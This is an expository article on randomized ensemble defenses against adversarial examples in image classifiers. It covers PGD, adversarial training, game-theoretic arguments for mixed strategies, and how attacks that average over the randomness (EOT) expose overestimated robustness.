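# Randomized ensemble defenses against adversarial examples and the attacks that tested them

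## What is a randomized classifier, and how is its robustness measured?

A randomized ensemble is a set of classifiers from which a system draws one at random, with fixed probabilities, to answer each query. Researchers proposed the idea as a defense against adversarial examples, which are inputs, usually images, that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. Attacks should be harder when the attacker cannot tell which classifier will answer. But the randomness also makes the system harder to test, and a weak test makes any defense look more robust than it is. A randomized ensemble may therefore appear robust only because it was tested poorly.

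In *Lattice Climber Attack*, Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre (2025) write that most randomized classifiers proved less robust than their inventors had claimed, and attribute much of this to evaluations that used attacks unsuited to random models. RobustBench, a public benchmark of defenses, treats randomness at prediction time as a reason to exclude a defense, because such defenses often hinder gradient-based attacks without adding much robustness.

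### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

Much of the experimental work on randomized ensembles uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three color values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers. The usual budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each number by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, about 3 percent of the range.

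The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ caps a norm of the perturbation $\delta$ that the attacker adds to the image $x$. The figure 8/255 refers to the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single number. Some experiments instead cap the $\ell_2$ norm, the Euclidean length of the whole change, so a robustness figure means little without its norm and budget. The cap stands in for the requirement that a person looking at the picture should not notice the change, which nobody knows how to write down formally. Without a cap, the defender's task is hopeless. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may shift each pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture uniformly gray.

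In the CIFAR-10 experiments in *Randomization matters* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020), an ordinary network classified 88 percent of clean test images correctly, but none when attacked with a budget of only 8/255.

### Projected gradient descent

The attacker wants to maximize the zero-one loss, which equals 1 when the label is wrong and 0 when it is right. This loss is flat almost everywhere, so a small change to a pixel usually doesn't affect it. Attacks therefore maximize a smooth substitute, typically the cross-entropy loss, which rises as the network assigns less probability to the correct label.

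Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to do the climbing. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the update from step $k$ to step $k+1$ is

$$\delta_{k+1} = \mathrm{clip}\big(\delta_k + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g_k),\,-\epsilon,\,\epsilon\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $g_k$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, taken at $x+\delta_k$. The attack usually starts from a random point within the budget. The gradient has one entry for each of the 3,072 numbers, and the sign of an entry tells the attacker whether to raise or lower that number. Every number with a non-zero gradient moves by the full step $\eta$, however small its gradient, and the clip then pulls back any number that has overshot the budget. Pinot and colleagues took 100 steps of size 2/255. At that rate a number that starts unchanged and always moves the same way reaches its limit after four steps; the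 rest of the run serves the numbers whose gradients change sign as the image shifts. (The name says descent although the attack climbs. It descends on the negative of the loss.) An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, makes a single jump of size $\epsilon$ and stops.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at different perturbations with nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. Their evidence came from single networks, each with one loss surface.

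### Adversarial training, the defense to beat

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Ordinary training picks network parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss $L$ small on clean images. Adversarial training makes the average loss small on the worst images the attacker can produce:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

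In practice, the trainer runs PGD against the current network, updates the network on the perturbed images with their original labels, and repeats this throughout training. This only approximates the inner maximum, because PGD isn't guaranteed to find the perturbation that maximizes the loss.

In the comparison by Pinot and colleagues, an adversarially trained network kept 42 percent accuracy under PGD at 8/255, while the ordinary network fell to zero. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on clean images from 88 to 83 percent. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) still described adversarial training as the strongest empirical defense to have survived scrutiny. A randomized ensemble is worth using only if it beats a single network trained this way.

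### Drawing a member versus averaging the members

In the broadest sense, a randomized classifier assigns each input a probability distribution over labels and samples a label from it. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021) note in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* that this definition includes deterministic classifiers, which give one label all the probability. It also includes defenses that add random noise to the image or to the network's activations or parameters.

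A randomized ensemble is the finite case. It consists of members $f_1,\dots,f_M$ and sampling weights $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_M$, which are non-negative and sum to 1. For each query the system draws an index $i$ with probability $\alpha_i$ and returns $f_i(x)$. The draw must not depend on $x$; otherwise an attacker could steer it by altering the image. The expected zero-one loss on an image $x$ with true label $y$ is

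$$\ell(x,y)=\sum_{i=1}^{M}\alpha_i\,\mathbf{1}\{f_i(x)\neq y\},$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. In words, the loss is the total weight of the members that get the image wrong, which is also the probability that the system gives a wrong answer.

An averaged ensemble uses the same members differently. It runs all of them on every query, adds up their scores for each label and returns the label with the highest total. Suppose three members look at a picture of a cat and assign these probabilities:

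| | Cat | Dog | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | cat |
| Member 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | dog |
| Member 3 | 0.45 | 0.55 | dog |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.42 | cat |

The averaged ensemble answers "cat" every time, because member 1 is confident and the other two are not. Its loss is 0. A randomized ensemble with equal weights answers "cat" a third of the time, so its loss is 2/3. With weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the loss would be 0.2. The members' confidence doesn't affect the randomized ensemble's loss. If an attacker lowers only member 1's probability for "cat", from 0.90 to 0.60, the average for "cat" falls to 0.48 and the averaged ensemble wrongly answers "dog" every time. The randomized ensemble's loss stays the same, because member 1 still answers "cat" whenever it is drawn. An attacker can raise a randomized ensemble's loss only by pushing the input across at least one member's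 decision boundary.

A randomized ensemble also needs less computation than an averaged ensemble, because it runs only one network per query, however many members it has, while an averaged ensemble runs them all. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, put the extra computation for recent averaged ensembles at four to five times that of a single network. The reduced computation alone could make a randomized ensemble attractive for a device with a small processor, provided the ensemble is actually robust.

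### What the attacker knows

*On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual threat model. The attacker knows the architecture and parameters of every member, any preprocessing, the sampling weights and all the gradients, and may query the system without limit while preparing the attack. The attacker knows everything except which member the system will draw, and cannot influence that draw. The defender first fixes the members and sampling weights, the attacker then commits to one perturbation for the image, and the system finally draws a member.

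Averaging over images gives the adversarial risk, the expected error under the best possible attack:

$$R=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\;\sum_{i=1}^{M}\alpha_i\,\mathbf{1}\{f_i(x+\delta)\neq y\}\Big].$$

True robust accuracy is $1-R$. The maximum in this formula is outside the sum, so the attacker must choose a single $\delta$ to use against all the members. If the attacker could see the draw first, the maximum would move inside the sum, with a separate $\delta$ for each member, and the risk would become the weighted average of the members' individual risks. An average is never lower than its smallest term, so the defender could do at least as well by deploying the best member alone. A randomized ensemble can therefore beat its best member only if the draw stays secret until the attacker has committed to a $\delta$.

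Limiting the attacker to one perturbation per input does not weaken the attack, even though the defender can randomize. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) shows that against a fixed mixture, some best attack always maps each input to a single altered input. An attacker who flipped a coin between two perturbations would get the average of their two losses, and the perturbation with the higher loss does at least as well.

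### Why the score is an expectation

Once the attacker has committed, their choice determines only the probability that the ensemble classifies the image correctly. Expected accuracy measures this probability, which is equivalent to the share of correct answers over a long run of queries. Running the ensemble once per test image would give a noisier number that changed with every run. The evaluator can compute the expectation without repeated sampling by running each member on the attacked image and adding up the weights of those that answer correctly. Pinot and colleagues scored their ensembles this way. With two equally weighted members, each image scores 0, 1/2 or 1.

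Expected accuracy does not show how failures are distributed across images. An expected accuracy of 50 percent could mean that attacks always fail on half the images and always succeed on the other half, or that an attack on any image succeeds half the time. The two cases are equivalent for an attacker who gets one attempt at a randomly chosen image, but an attacker who can try again will succeed on far more images in the second case. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues therefore treat repeated attempts as a different threat model.

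### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Adversarial risk depends on the maximum loss over all perturbations within the budget, and nobody can check them all for a deep network. An attack produces one candidate per image. The loss at that candidate cannot exceed the maximum, so accuracy under attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy on the same images, and the measured risk is a lower bound on adversarial risk. Although a successful attack proves that a weakness exists, an attack may fail only because it is poor.

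In 2017, Mądry and colleagues tested one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network against several attacks with a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. Its accuracy was 56.1 percent against the fast gradient sign method, 50.0 percent against PGD with 7 steps and 45.8 percent against PGD with 20 steps. It was 46.8 percent against an attack with a different loss and 30 steps, so more steps do not guarantee a stronger attack. These results show only that the network's true robust accuracy on those images is at most 45.8 percent.

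This makes defenses hard to compare. If one defense scores ten points above another under the same attack, it may be more robust, or the attack may be poorly suited to it. Evaluators therefore ask for adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the defense. For defenses that add random noise, the usual adaptation is expectation over transformation (EOT), which attacks the average over many random draws instead of a single one. In a randomized ensemble, that average is an exact sum over the members, so sampling error cannot explain an inflated score.

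### The vocabulary of games

The case for randomizing comes from game theory. In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains, the other loses. Here the players are the defender and the attacker, who compete over the classifier's error under attack. A pure strategy is a single move, which is one classifier for the defender or one rule that assigns a perturbation to each input for the attacker. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies, and a randomized ensemble is a mixed strategy for the defender.

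A best response is a move that does as well as possible against a given move by the opponent. The attacker's best response is a perturbation rule that maximizes the classifier's error, and the defender's is a classifier that minimizes error on the inputs a given attack produces. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing strategy alone. The equilibrium is pure if both strategies are pure, and mixed if the players may randomize. Rock-paper-scissors has no pure equilibrium, since any fixed move loses to another, but it has a mixed one in which both players choose each move a third of the time. In the threat model for randomized ensembles, the attacker moves second and knows the members and their weights, so the defender needs the mixture that minimizes the error caused by the attacker's best response.

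## Why does game theory suggest choosing a classifier at random?

Suppose a defender has two classifiers, $f_1$ and $f_2$, which both label a certain image correctly. The attacker has two perturbations within the budget: $\delta_1$ fools only $f_1$, and $\delta_2$ fools only $f_2$. The defender's loss is then:

| | $\delta_1$ | $\delta_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 1 | 0 |
| $f_2$ | 0 | 1 |

If the defender always uses $f_1$, the attacker uses $\delta_1$ and succeeds every time, so the loss is 1. Always using $f_2$ also gives a loss of 1, because the attacker switches to $\delta_2$.

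If the defender uses $f_1$ with probability $p$ and $f_2$ otherwise, $\delta_1$ succeeds with probability $p$ and $\delta_2$ with probability $1-p$. An attacker who knows $p$ picks whichever is more likely to succeed, so the expected loss is $\max(p,\,1-p)$. This is smallest at $p=1/2$, where it equals 1/2, half the loss from using either classifier alone.

The defender cannot get the expected loss below 1/2, because an attacker who picks $\delta_1$ or $\delta_2$ with equal probability succeeds half the time against either classifier. The value of the game is therefore 1/2. If neither player randomizes, the loss is 1 when the attacker sees the classifier before choosing and 0 when the defender sees the perturbation before choosing.

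If the attacker also has a third perturbation, $\delta_3$, that fools both classifiers, it succeeds whichever one the system draws, so the loss is 1 for every $p$ and randomizing gains nothing. Across a data set, the gain depends on how often such a shared perturbation exists. Suppose one exists for 80 percent of images, and for the rest the attacker can fool either classifier but not both at once. The equal mixture then has a risk of $0.8 + 0.2\times 0.5 = 0.9$, compared with 1 for each classifier alone. An evaluator whose attack missed all the shared perturbations would measure a risk of 0.5 and greatly overestimate the mixture's robustness.

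### An example on a line

Meunier and colleagues give a small classification problem in which both situations occur. The inputs are points on a line, and the attacker can move each by at most 1. Half the examples are negative, all at 0. The other half are positive, split evenly between $-1$ and $1$. Classifier $f_1$ labels only points left of $-1/2$ as positive, and $f_2$ labels only points right of $1/2$ as positive. Each misses one of the two positive groups, so its error before any attack is 1/4.

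The attacker can raise either classifier's error to 1. Against $f_1$, for example, the attacker only needs to move the negative examples from 0 to $-1$ and the positive examples from $-1$ to 0, since $f_1$ already misclassifies the positive examples at 1.

An equal mixture protects the negative examples half the time, because moving them to $-1$ fools only $f_1$ and moving them to $1$ fools only $f_2$, as in the two-by-two game. It doesn't protect the positive examples, because the attacker can move them all to 0, which both classifiers label negative. The mixture's risk is therefore $\tfrac12\times\tfrac12+\tfrac12\times 1=\tfrac34$.

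That is an improvement on 1, but only for a defender who is limited to $f_1$ and $f_2$. A classifier that labels every point negative has an adversarial risk of 1/2, which is lower than the mixture's, because it is wrong only on the positive half and no attack can change its answers. No classifier, random or not, can do better, because the attacker can move all the positive examples to 0 and make them identical to the negative ones. A constant classifier is of little practical use. Rafael Pinot notes in his doctoral thesis, *On the impact of randomization on robustness in machine learning*, that such trivial classifiers sacrifice ordinary accuracy. Here the error without an attack doubles from 1/4 to 1/2. But the example shows that a mixture can have a lower adversarial risk than both of its members and still have a higher one than some other single classifier.

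### An attacker who pays for each move

In *Randomization matters*, Pinot and colleagues let the defender choose from a much larger set of classifiers. Their game has two classes, positive and negative, and the defender may use the sign of any continuous function as a classifier. For each class, the attacker chooses a rule that moves every input by at most $\epsilon$. Both players have infinitely many moves, so the classical theorems that guarantee an equilibrium do not apply. Pinot and colleagues also assume that examples of both classes can occur anywhere in the input space, so the classes always overlap.

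This game can have a pure equilibrium. The paper illustrates it with two bell curves on a line, one for each class, and a boundary halfway between them. The attacker moves every example toward the other class by the full budget, including those too far from the boundary to cross it and those already on the wrong side. Both curves shift toward the center by the same amount, so the halfway point is still the best boundary and the defender has no reason to move it. If the curves have means of $-1$ and $1$ and a standard deviation of 1, a budget of 1/2 raises the error from 16 to 31 percent.

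Pinot and colleagues dismiss this equilibrium as pathological, because it requires an attacker who alters inputs even when this achieves nothing. For a self-driving car, it would mean altering every image the camera might receive on any trip. They therefore charge the attacker, who now maximizes

$$R(h,\phi)-\lambda\,\Omega(\phi), \qquad 0<\lambda<1,$$

where $R(h,\phi)$ is the error of classifier $h$ under attack $\phi$, $\Omega(\phi)$ is a penalty and $\lambda$ is its price. This whole quantity is the penalized risk, which the defender tries to keep low. The paper considers two penalties. The mass penalty is the fraction of inputs that the attacker moves, and it stands in for limits such as the number of queries an attacker can send. The norm penalty is the average distance moved, which resembles the objective of a well-known attack by Carlini and Wagner that searches for small perturbations.

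Under the mass penalty, the attacker gains 1 for fooling the classifier on an input it would have got right, and loses $\lambda$ for moving that input. Since $\lambda$ is less than 1, the attack is worthwhile whenever it can succeed. The attacker leaves all other inputs alone, because they are either already misclassified or more than $\epsilon$ from the boundary and so cannot cross it. So against a single deterministic classifier, the penalty does not reduce the number of errors and only deters moves that would not have added any.

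### Why no deterministic classifier is a stable choice

Pinot and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that the game has no pure Nash equilibrium with either penalty, because no classifier is a best response to the attack that works best against it.

Any classifier $h$ has a strip of points on its positive side that lie within $\epsilon$ of the boundary. The attacker moves the positive examples in this strip across the boundary, but leaves the negative examples because $h$ already mislabels them. After the attack, the strip contains only negative examples. A defender who knew this attack was coming would relabel the whole strip negative, so $h$ is not a best response. Relabeling the strip moves the boundary, and the attacker responds with a new attack at the new boundary.

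(The argument requires a boundary to exist, and the proof passes over a degenerate exception. If the positive class is more likely at every point, a classifier that labels everything positive is already the best one when nobody attacks, and an attacker cannot change its answers. The two players are then in a pure equilibrium despite the penalty.)

Pinot and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can never produce a perfect defense, because once the classifier has adapted to one attack, a different attack becomes optimal. They also conclude that an attack designed in advance to work against any classifier must be weaker than one tailored to a particular classifier.

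However, the theorem alone does not show that randomization is better. In the usual threat model, the defender cannot respond to the attack, so a deterministic classifier could have the lowest possible risk even if it is not a best response to the attack used against it. Showing that a mixture is better requires comparing its risk directly with that of deterministic classifiers.

### Mixing a classifier with the best response to its attack

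Theorem 2 makes that comparison. Start with any deterministic classifier $h_1$ and find the attack that works best against it. Let $h_2$ be the defender's best response to that attack. The mixture draws $h_1$ with probability $\alpha$ and $h_2$ with probability $1-\alpha$. Under the mass penalty, Pinot and colleagues prove that the mixture has a strictly lower penalized risk than $h_1$, provided that

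$$\max(\lambda,\,1-\lambda)<\alpha<1.$$

The classifier $h_2$ labels the strip next to $h_1$'s boundary negative, so a negative example that the attacker pushes into the strip fools $h_1$ but not $h_2$. However, the attacker can now fool $h_2$ by pushing in positive examples from just beyond the strip, which were safe before. The defender has to set the sampling weights so that the added protection outweighs this new vulnerability.

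The paper illustrates this trade with a drawing of two classes of points separated by a straight line. The line is the Bayes-optimal classifier, which has the lowest error when nobody attacks. The attacker can fool it on 8 points. Adversarial training bends the boundary, which prevents 5 of these attacks but allows 4 new ones, for a total of 7. Choosing with equal probability between the straight line and the best response to the attack on it does slightly better. Six of the original attacks now succeed only half the time, which subtracts 3 from the expected total. Three new attacks become possible and also succeed half the time, which adds 1.5. The expected number of successful attacks is $8-3+1.5=6.5$.

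The paper does not give the score of $h_2$ on its own, which a defender would want to know before choosing a mixture. If $h_2$ alone stopped all six attacks and was fooled only by the three new ones, it would score $8-6+3=5$ and beat the mixture. If the attacker could fool $h_2$ on some of those six points in another way, its score would be worse than 5. Theorem 2 also does not cover equal weights, because it requires $\alpha > \max(\lambda,1-\lambda)$, which is always at least 1/2.

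### What Theorem 2 covers

The standard benchmarks do not penalize the attacker, so $\lambda=0$ and the condition on the weights becomes $1<\alpha<1$, which no weight satisfies. The theorem therefore provides no guarantee against this attacker. Pinot and colleagues do not draw this conclusion themselves, but it follows from the theorem's stated condition. The range of allowed weights narrows as the penalty shrinks, with $\alpha$ having to exceed 0.5 when $\lambda=0.5$, 0.9 when $\lambda=0.1$, and 0.99 when $\lambda=0.01$.

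The proof shows why the penalty is needed. In the one-dimensional case, $h_1$'s boundary is at 0, with the positive side to the right. The strip runs from 0 to $\epsilon$, and $h_2$ differs from $h_1$ only there. The table gives the proof's scores for a mixture with $\alpha=0.8$. Each entry is the attacker's best net score on one input, which is the probability of an error minus the penalty if the attacker moves the input.

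| Example and its position | $h_1$ alone, $\lambda=0.3$ | Mixture, $\lambda=0.3$ | $h_1$ alone, $\lambda=0$ | Mixture, $\lambda=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative, $-\epsilon$ to 0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Positive, 0 to $\epsilon$ | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Negative, 0 to $\epsilon$ | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Positive, $\epsilon$ to $2\epsilon$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

When the penalty for moving an example is 0.3, the mixture lowers the attacker's score on both groups of negative examples and raises it on none. The positive examples between $\epsilon$ and $2\epsilon$ are newly exposed, but pushing one into the strip would succeed with probability 0.2 and incur a penalty of 0.3, so the attacker leaves them alone. Similarly, the mixture already misclassifies a negative example in the strip 80 percent of the time, and raising this to 100 percent isn't worth the 0.3 penalty.

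Without a penalty for moving examples, this mixture never beats the better of its two classifiers. The attacker then makes both moves, and the mixture helps only on the negative examples between $-\epsilon$ and 0, where it lowers the expected error by 0.2 each. It raises the expected error by 0.2 on each positive example between $\epsilon$ and $2\epsilon$. Whether this is a net gain depends on which group is more common. But both changes are proportional to $h_2$'s weight, so if a weight of 0.2 is an improvement, a weight of 1 is a bigger one, and the defender should use $h_2$ alone. Otherwise, the defender should keep $h_1$.

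The same calculation limits the gain that the theorem guarantees. The penalized risk falls by $1-\alpha$ times the probability that an example is negative and lies between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. Because $\alpha$ must exceed $1-\lambda$, the fall is always smaller than $\lambda$. Pinot and colleagues rightly say that a small restraint on the attacker is enough to destroy the trivial equilibrium, but the theorem then guarantees only a small benefit from mixing.

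The version for the norm penalty has the same limit. It requires $h_1$'s weight $\alpha$ to exceed $1-\lambda\delta$ for some distance $\delta$ smaller than $\epsilon$, so $\alpha$ must be greater than $1-\lambda\epsilon$. With an $\ell_2$ budget of $\epsilon = 0.4$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, $\alpha$ must be above 0.8. The range of allowed weights also shrinks to nothing as $\lambda$ goes to zero.

Boosted Adversarial Training (BAT) is the two-classifier defense that Pinot and colleagues built on Theorem 2. In their main experiments, its starting classifier has a weight of 0.8. (They report this as $\alpha = 0.2$ because, in their description of BAT, $\alpha$ changes to mean the weight of the added classifier.) Theorem 2 covers a weight of 0.8 only if $\lambda$ lies between 0.2 and 0.8, so the attacker's penalty for altering an image must be at least a fifth of the reward for a success. Pinot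 and colleagues cite the theorem as ensuring that BAT performs at least as well as its starting classifier, but the PGD attack in their experiments had no such penalty. The theorem also assumes that $h_2$ is an exact best response, which a trained network can only approximate.

The penalty can be realistic for an attacker who risks detection with every altered input, and in his thesis Pinot claims an advantage for randomized classifiers specifically against "realistic adversaries". But someone who prepares a single image on their own computer faces almost no penalty for changing it. A defender who wants a worst-case guarantee has to plan for that person too.

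### A pure equilibrium without the penalty

For the unpenalized attacker, the equilibrium between the two bell curves is an instance of a general result. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, prove that a pure equilibrium exists for two classes in ordinary Euclidean space when the defender may use any decision region. Their attacker alters the distribution of each class without moving any probability further than $\epsilon$, so it can split the examples at one point among several destinations. The defender uses a single deterministic classifier.

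The defender gains nothing by randomizing at such an equilibrium. Every deterministic classifier has at least the equilibrium error under the equilibrium attack. A mixture's error under that attack is the average of its members' errors, so it is also at least the equilibrium error. This agrees with the example on the line, where the constant classifier and the attack that moves all positive examples to 0 form a pure equilibrium with an error of 1/2.

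Pydi and Jog thus reach the opposite conclusion from Pinot and colleagues about pure equilibria, and the main difference between their games is the penalty. Pydi and Jog's result depends on the defender being free to choose any region. In practice, a defender with a limited set of classifiers, such as $f_1$ and $f_2$ on the line, may still benefit from mixing them.

### When both players randomize

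Pinot and colleagues left open whether their game has an equilibrium when both players can randomize. Meunier and colleagues answered this question for the unpenalized attacker, and their result holds for any set of classifiers.

The example on the line shows why the attacker might need to randomize. Suppose the defender uses the equal mixture of $f_1$ and $f_2$, and the attacker always moves the negative examples from 0 to 1. This is a best response to the mixture, and the risk is 3/4. But a defender who knew the attacker's strategy could switch to $f_1$, which labels the point 1 negative, and reduce the risk to 1/2. If the attacker instead flips a coin for each negative example and sends it to $-1$ or $1$, the risk against the mixture is still 3/4, but the defender can no longer reduce it by switching to $f_1$ or $f_2$. These two strategies form a mixed equilibrium when the defender has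 only $f_1$ and $f_2$ to choose from.

The general theorem concerns the order of play. Let $\mu$ be a probability distribution over classifiers, and let $Q$ be a data distribution that the attacker can produce by moving each example at most $\epsilon$, at random if they wish. Write $L(\mu,Q)$ for the expected loss. Meunier and colleagues prove that

$$\inf_{\mu}\,\max_{Q}\,L(\mu,Q)=\max_{Q}\,\inf_{\mu}\,L(\mu,Q).$$

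The defender commits to a mixture first on the left side and the attacker responds, while the order is reversed on the right. The difference between the two sides, called the duality gap, is zero by the theorem. In the two-by-two game, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0 if neither player randomizes, and both sides are 1/2 if both players do.

The proof relies on randomization, which makes the expected loss linear in both $\mu$ and $Q$. The set of distributions the attacker can produce is convex, because an attacker who flips a coin between two permitted attacks is still within the budget. The set is also compact, which ensures that the attacker's maximum exists. A minimax theorem by Ky Fan then gives the equality. The loss must meet some technical conditions, which the zero-one loss of an ordinary neural network does if a tie counts as an error.

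The attacker always has an optimal strategy, but the defender may only be able to approach the optimum. The theorem therefore guarantees approximate equilibria in general, meaning that for any positive tolerance, some mixture of classifiers comes within that tolerance of the lowest possible risk. If the defender has a finite list of classifiers, an exact equilibrium exists.

This means that a defender who publishes the sampling weights does no worse than in a game where the attacker has to commit first. It also means that some randomized attack, prepared without any knowledge of the defense, does as much damage to an optimal defender as an attack tailored to that defender's mixture. In the deterministic, penalized game of Pinot and colleagues, the attack prepared in advance was always weaker than the tailored one.

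### What the existence of an equilibrium does not provide

The best mixture is at least as good as the best single classifier, because a single classifier is a special case of a mixture, but a zero duality gap does not imply that the mixture is better. Meunier and colleagues describe a simple case in which the two are equally good. If the nearest examples of two classes are more than $2\epsilon$ apart, a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearer class makes no errors even under attack, so randomization cannot improve on it. The theorems of Pinot and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the classes overlap everywhere. Meunier and colleagues leave open exactly when randomization is necessary.

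The theorem also does not provide a way to find a good mixture. For a fixed list of $L$ classifiers, Meunier and colleagues give a procedure that repeatedly computes the best attack on the current mixture and shifts weight toward the members that withstand it. With exact attacks and the zero-one loss, the best mixture found in $T$ rounds is within $2\sqrt{L/T}$ of the optimal risk. For four classifiers, guaranteeing a risk within one percentage point of the optimum takes 160,000 rounds, although the procedure may converge much sooner. Each round requires the best attack on a mixture, which is NP-hard to find in general. The procedure also sets only the weights of existing classifiers. To train the classifiers as well, Meunier and colleagues used a heuristic without such a guarantee.

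The theorem doesn't limit the number of ensemble members either. An equilibrium strategy is a probability distribution over all the available parameter settings. A neural network has infinitely many of these, and approximating the equilibrium well might require more networks than anyone could train or store.

The gain may also be small. Meunier and colleagues tested their procedure on a two-dimensional problem where a cluster of negative examples lies between two clusters of positive ones, so no straight line can separate the classes. They generated ten linear classifiers at random and computed the best mixture of them. The mixture had a lower adversarial risk than the best single classifier only when the attacker's budget exceeded 2, a large budget given that the centers of neighboring clusters were 3 apart. On CIFAR-10, the mixtures they trained beat a single adversarially trained network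 by little more than one percentage point.

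## What happened to the first random defenses when attacks averaged over the randomness?

Researchers used the argument for mixed strategies to justify random defenses before BAT existed. In *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) describe a zero-sum game between defender and attacker. Because the best strategies in such games are generally mixed, they propose Stochastic Activation Pruning (SAP) as a mixed strategy for the defender. SAP randomly switches off some of the neurons in a single network on every run, rather than choosing among separately trained members. Other early defenses randomly altered the image instead of the network.

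### Stochastic Activation Pruning

Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers called activations. For a layer with activations $h_1,\dots,h_m$, SAP makes $r$ random draws with replacement, and each draw picks activation $j$ with probability

$$p_j=\frac{|h_j|}{\sum_{k}|h_k|}.$$

SAP zeroes every activation it never picked. It divides each of the others by $1-(1-p_j)^r$, the probability of picking it at least once, to keep each activation's expected value the same.

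If SAP makes four draws from a layer with activations 4, 3, 2 and 1, the largest activation survives 87 percent of the time and the smallest 34 percent. When the smallest survives, SAP raises it from 1 to 2.9 to compensate for the runs in which it is set to zero.

SAP works on a network that is already trained. Dhillon and colleagues applied it to a CIFAR-10 network, making as many draws in each layer as the layer had activations, and accuracy on clean images fell from 89.8 to 83.3 percent. The table gives accuracy in percent under an iterative attack that changed pixel values in steps of 1 on the 0-to-255 scale. When Dhillon and colleagues attacked SAP itself, they averaged the gradient over ten random runs at each step.

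| Budget (out of 255) | Undefended network | SAP, attack computed on SAP | SAP, attack computed on the undefended network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.3 | 82.0 | 75.2 |
| 2 | 50.1 | 80.2 | 67.0 |
| 4 | 31.0 | 76.7 | 50.8 |

At a budget of 4, SAP seems to more than double the network's accuracy. But the last column shows that an attacker who ignored SAP and attacked the undefended network did more damage than one who attacked SAP directly. An attacker with full access can always choose the more damaging attack, so the direct attack must have been poor. It was also short, with only four steps at the largest budget in the table. Dhillon and colleagues attribute the difference to the noise and computation involved in attacking SAP.

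The game-theoretic justification is weak too. It supports using the best mixed strategy, but nothing shows that SAP is close to it. Adding Gaussian noise to a network's weights or activations is also a mixed strategy, and when Dhillon and colleagues tried it, the noisy networks did worse than the undefended one for most perturbation sizes. They left open why SAP did better.

SAP also averages the outputs of several runs to make a prediction. *Stochastic Security* (2020) points out that the expected output of a random classifier is itself a deterministic classifier. With enough runs, SAP behaves like an averaged ensemble, and hidden random draws no longer protect it.

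### Random resizing and padding

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, enlarge each image from 299 by 299 pixels to a random size of up to 330 by 330, then place it at a random position in a black frame of 331 by 331. This gives 12,528 possible combinations of size and position. The idea is that an iterative attack fits its perturbation to one exact arrangement of pixels, so a small shift spoils the fit.

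They tested this on photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, using only images that their networks classified correctly. An iterative attack by Carlini and Wagner reduced the accuracy of a standard network, Inception-v3, to 0 percent. The defended network classified 96.9 percent of the same perturbed images correctly.

Xie and colleagues also attacked 21 fixed patterns at once. Accuracy fell to 0.6 percent on those patterns but was still 62.9 percent on freshly drawn ones, so the perturbations had fitted only the 21 patterns. A single-step attack with a budget of 10/255 reduced accuracy to 32.8 percent. Xie and colleagues considered an attack on all 12,528 patterns "computationally impossible". Combined with an adversarially trained network, the defense came second among 107 entries in a competition at the 2017 NIPS conference.

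### Averaging the gradient over random draws

An attacker doesn't have to try every pattern, because a random sample is enough to estimate an average. Expectation over transformation (EOT) makes use of this. Let $t$ stand for one random draw, whether of neurons to drop or of a resizing pattern, and let $f_t$ be the network that results. The attacker wants to raise the expected loss over $t$. The gradient of an expectation is the expectation of the gradients, so

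$$\nabla_\delta\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[L(f_t(x+\delta),y)\big]\;\approx\;\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\nabla_\delta\,L(f_{t_j}(x+\delta),y),$$

where $t_1,\dots,t_k$ are fresh draws at every step of the attack. The rest of PGD stays the same.

A gradient from one random draw shows how to fool the network under that draw, but the defense will use a different one. PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so the noise affects the attack only when it flips a sign. Suppose the noise is normally distributed and, for some pixel, its standard deviation is five times the size of the average gradient. One draw then gives the right sign 58 percent of the time. Averaging 10 draws raises this to 74 percent, 30 draws to 86 percent, and 100 draws to 98 percent.

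Each random draw requires its own forward and backward pass through the network, so averaging over $k$ draws takes $k$ times as much computation per attack step. The error of the average shrinks with the square root of $k$, so halving it takes four times as many draws. An evaluator who uses only a few draws to save time runs a weak attack and overestimates the defense's robustness.

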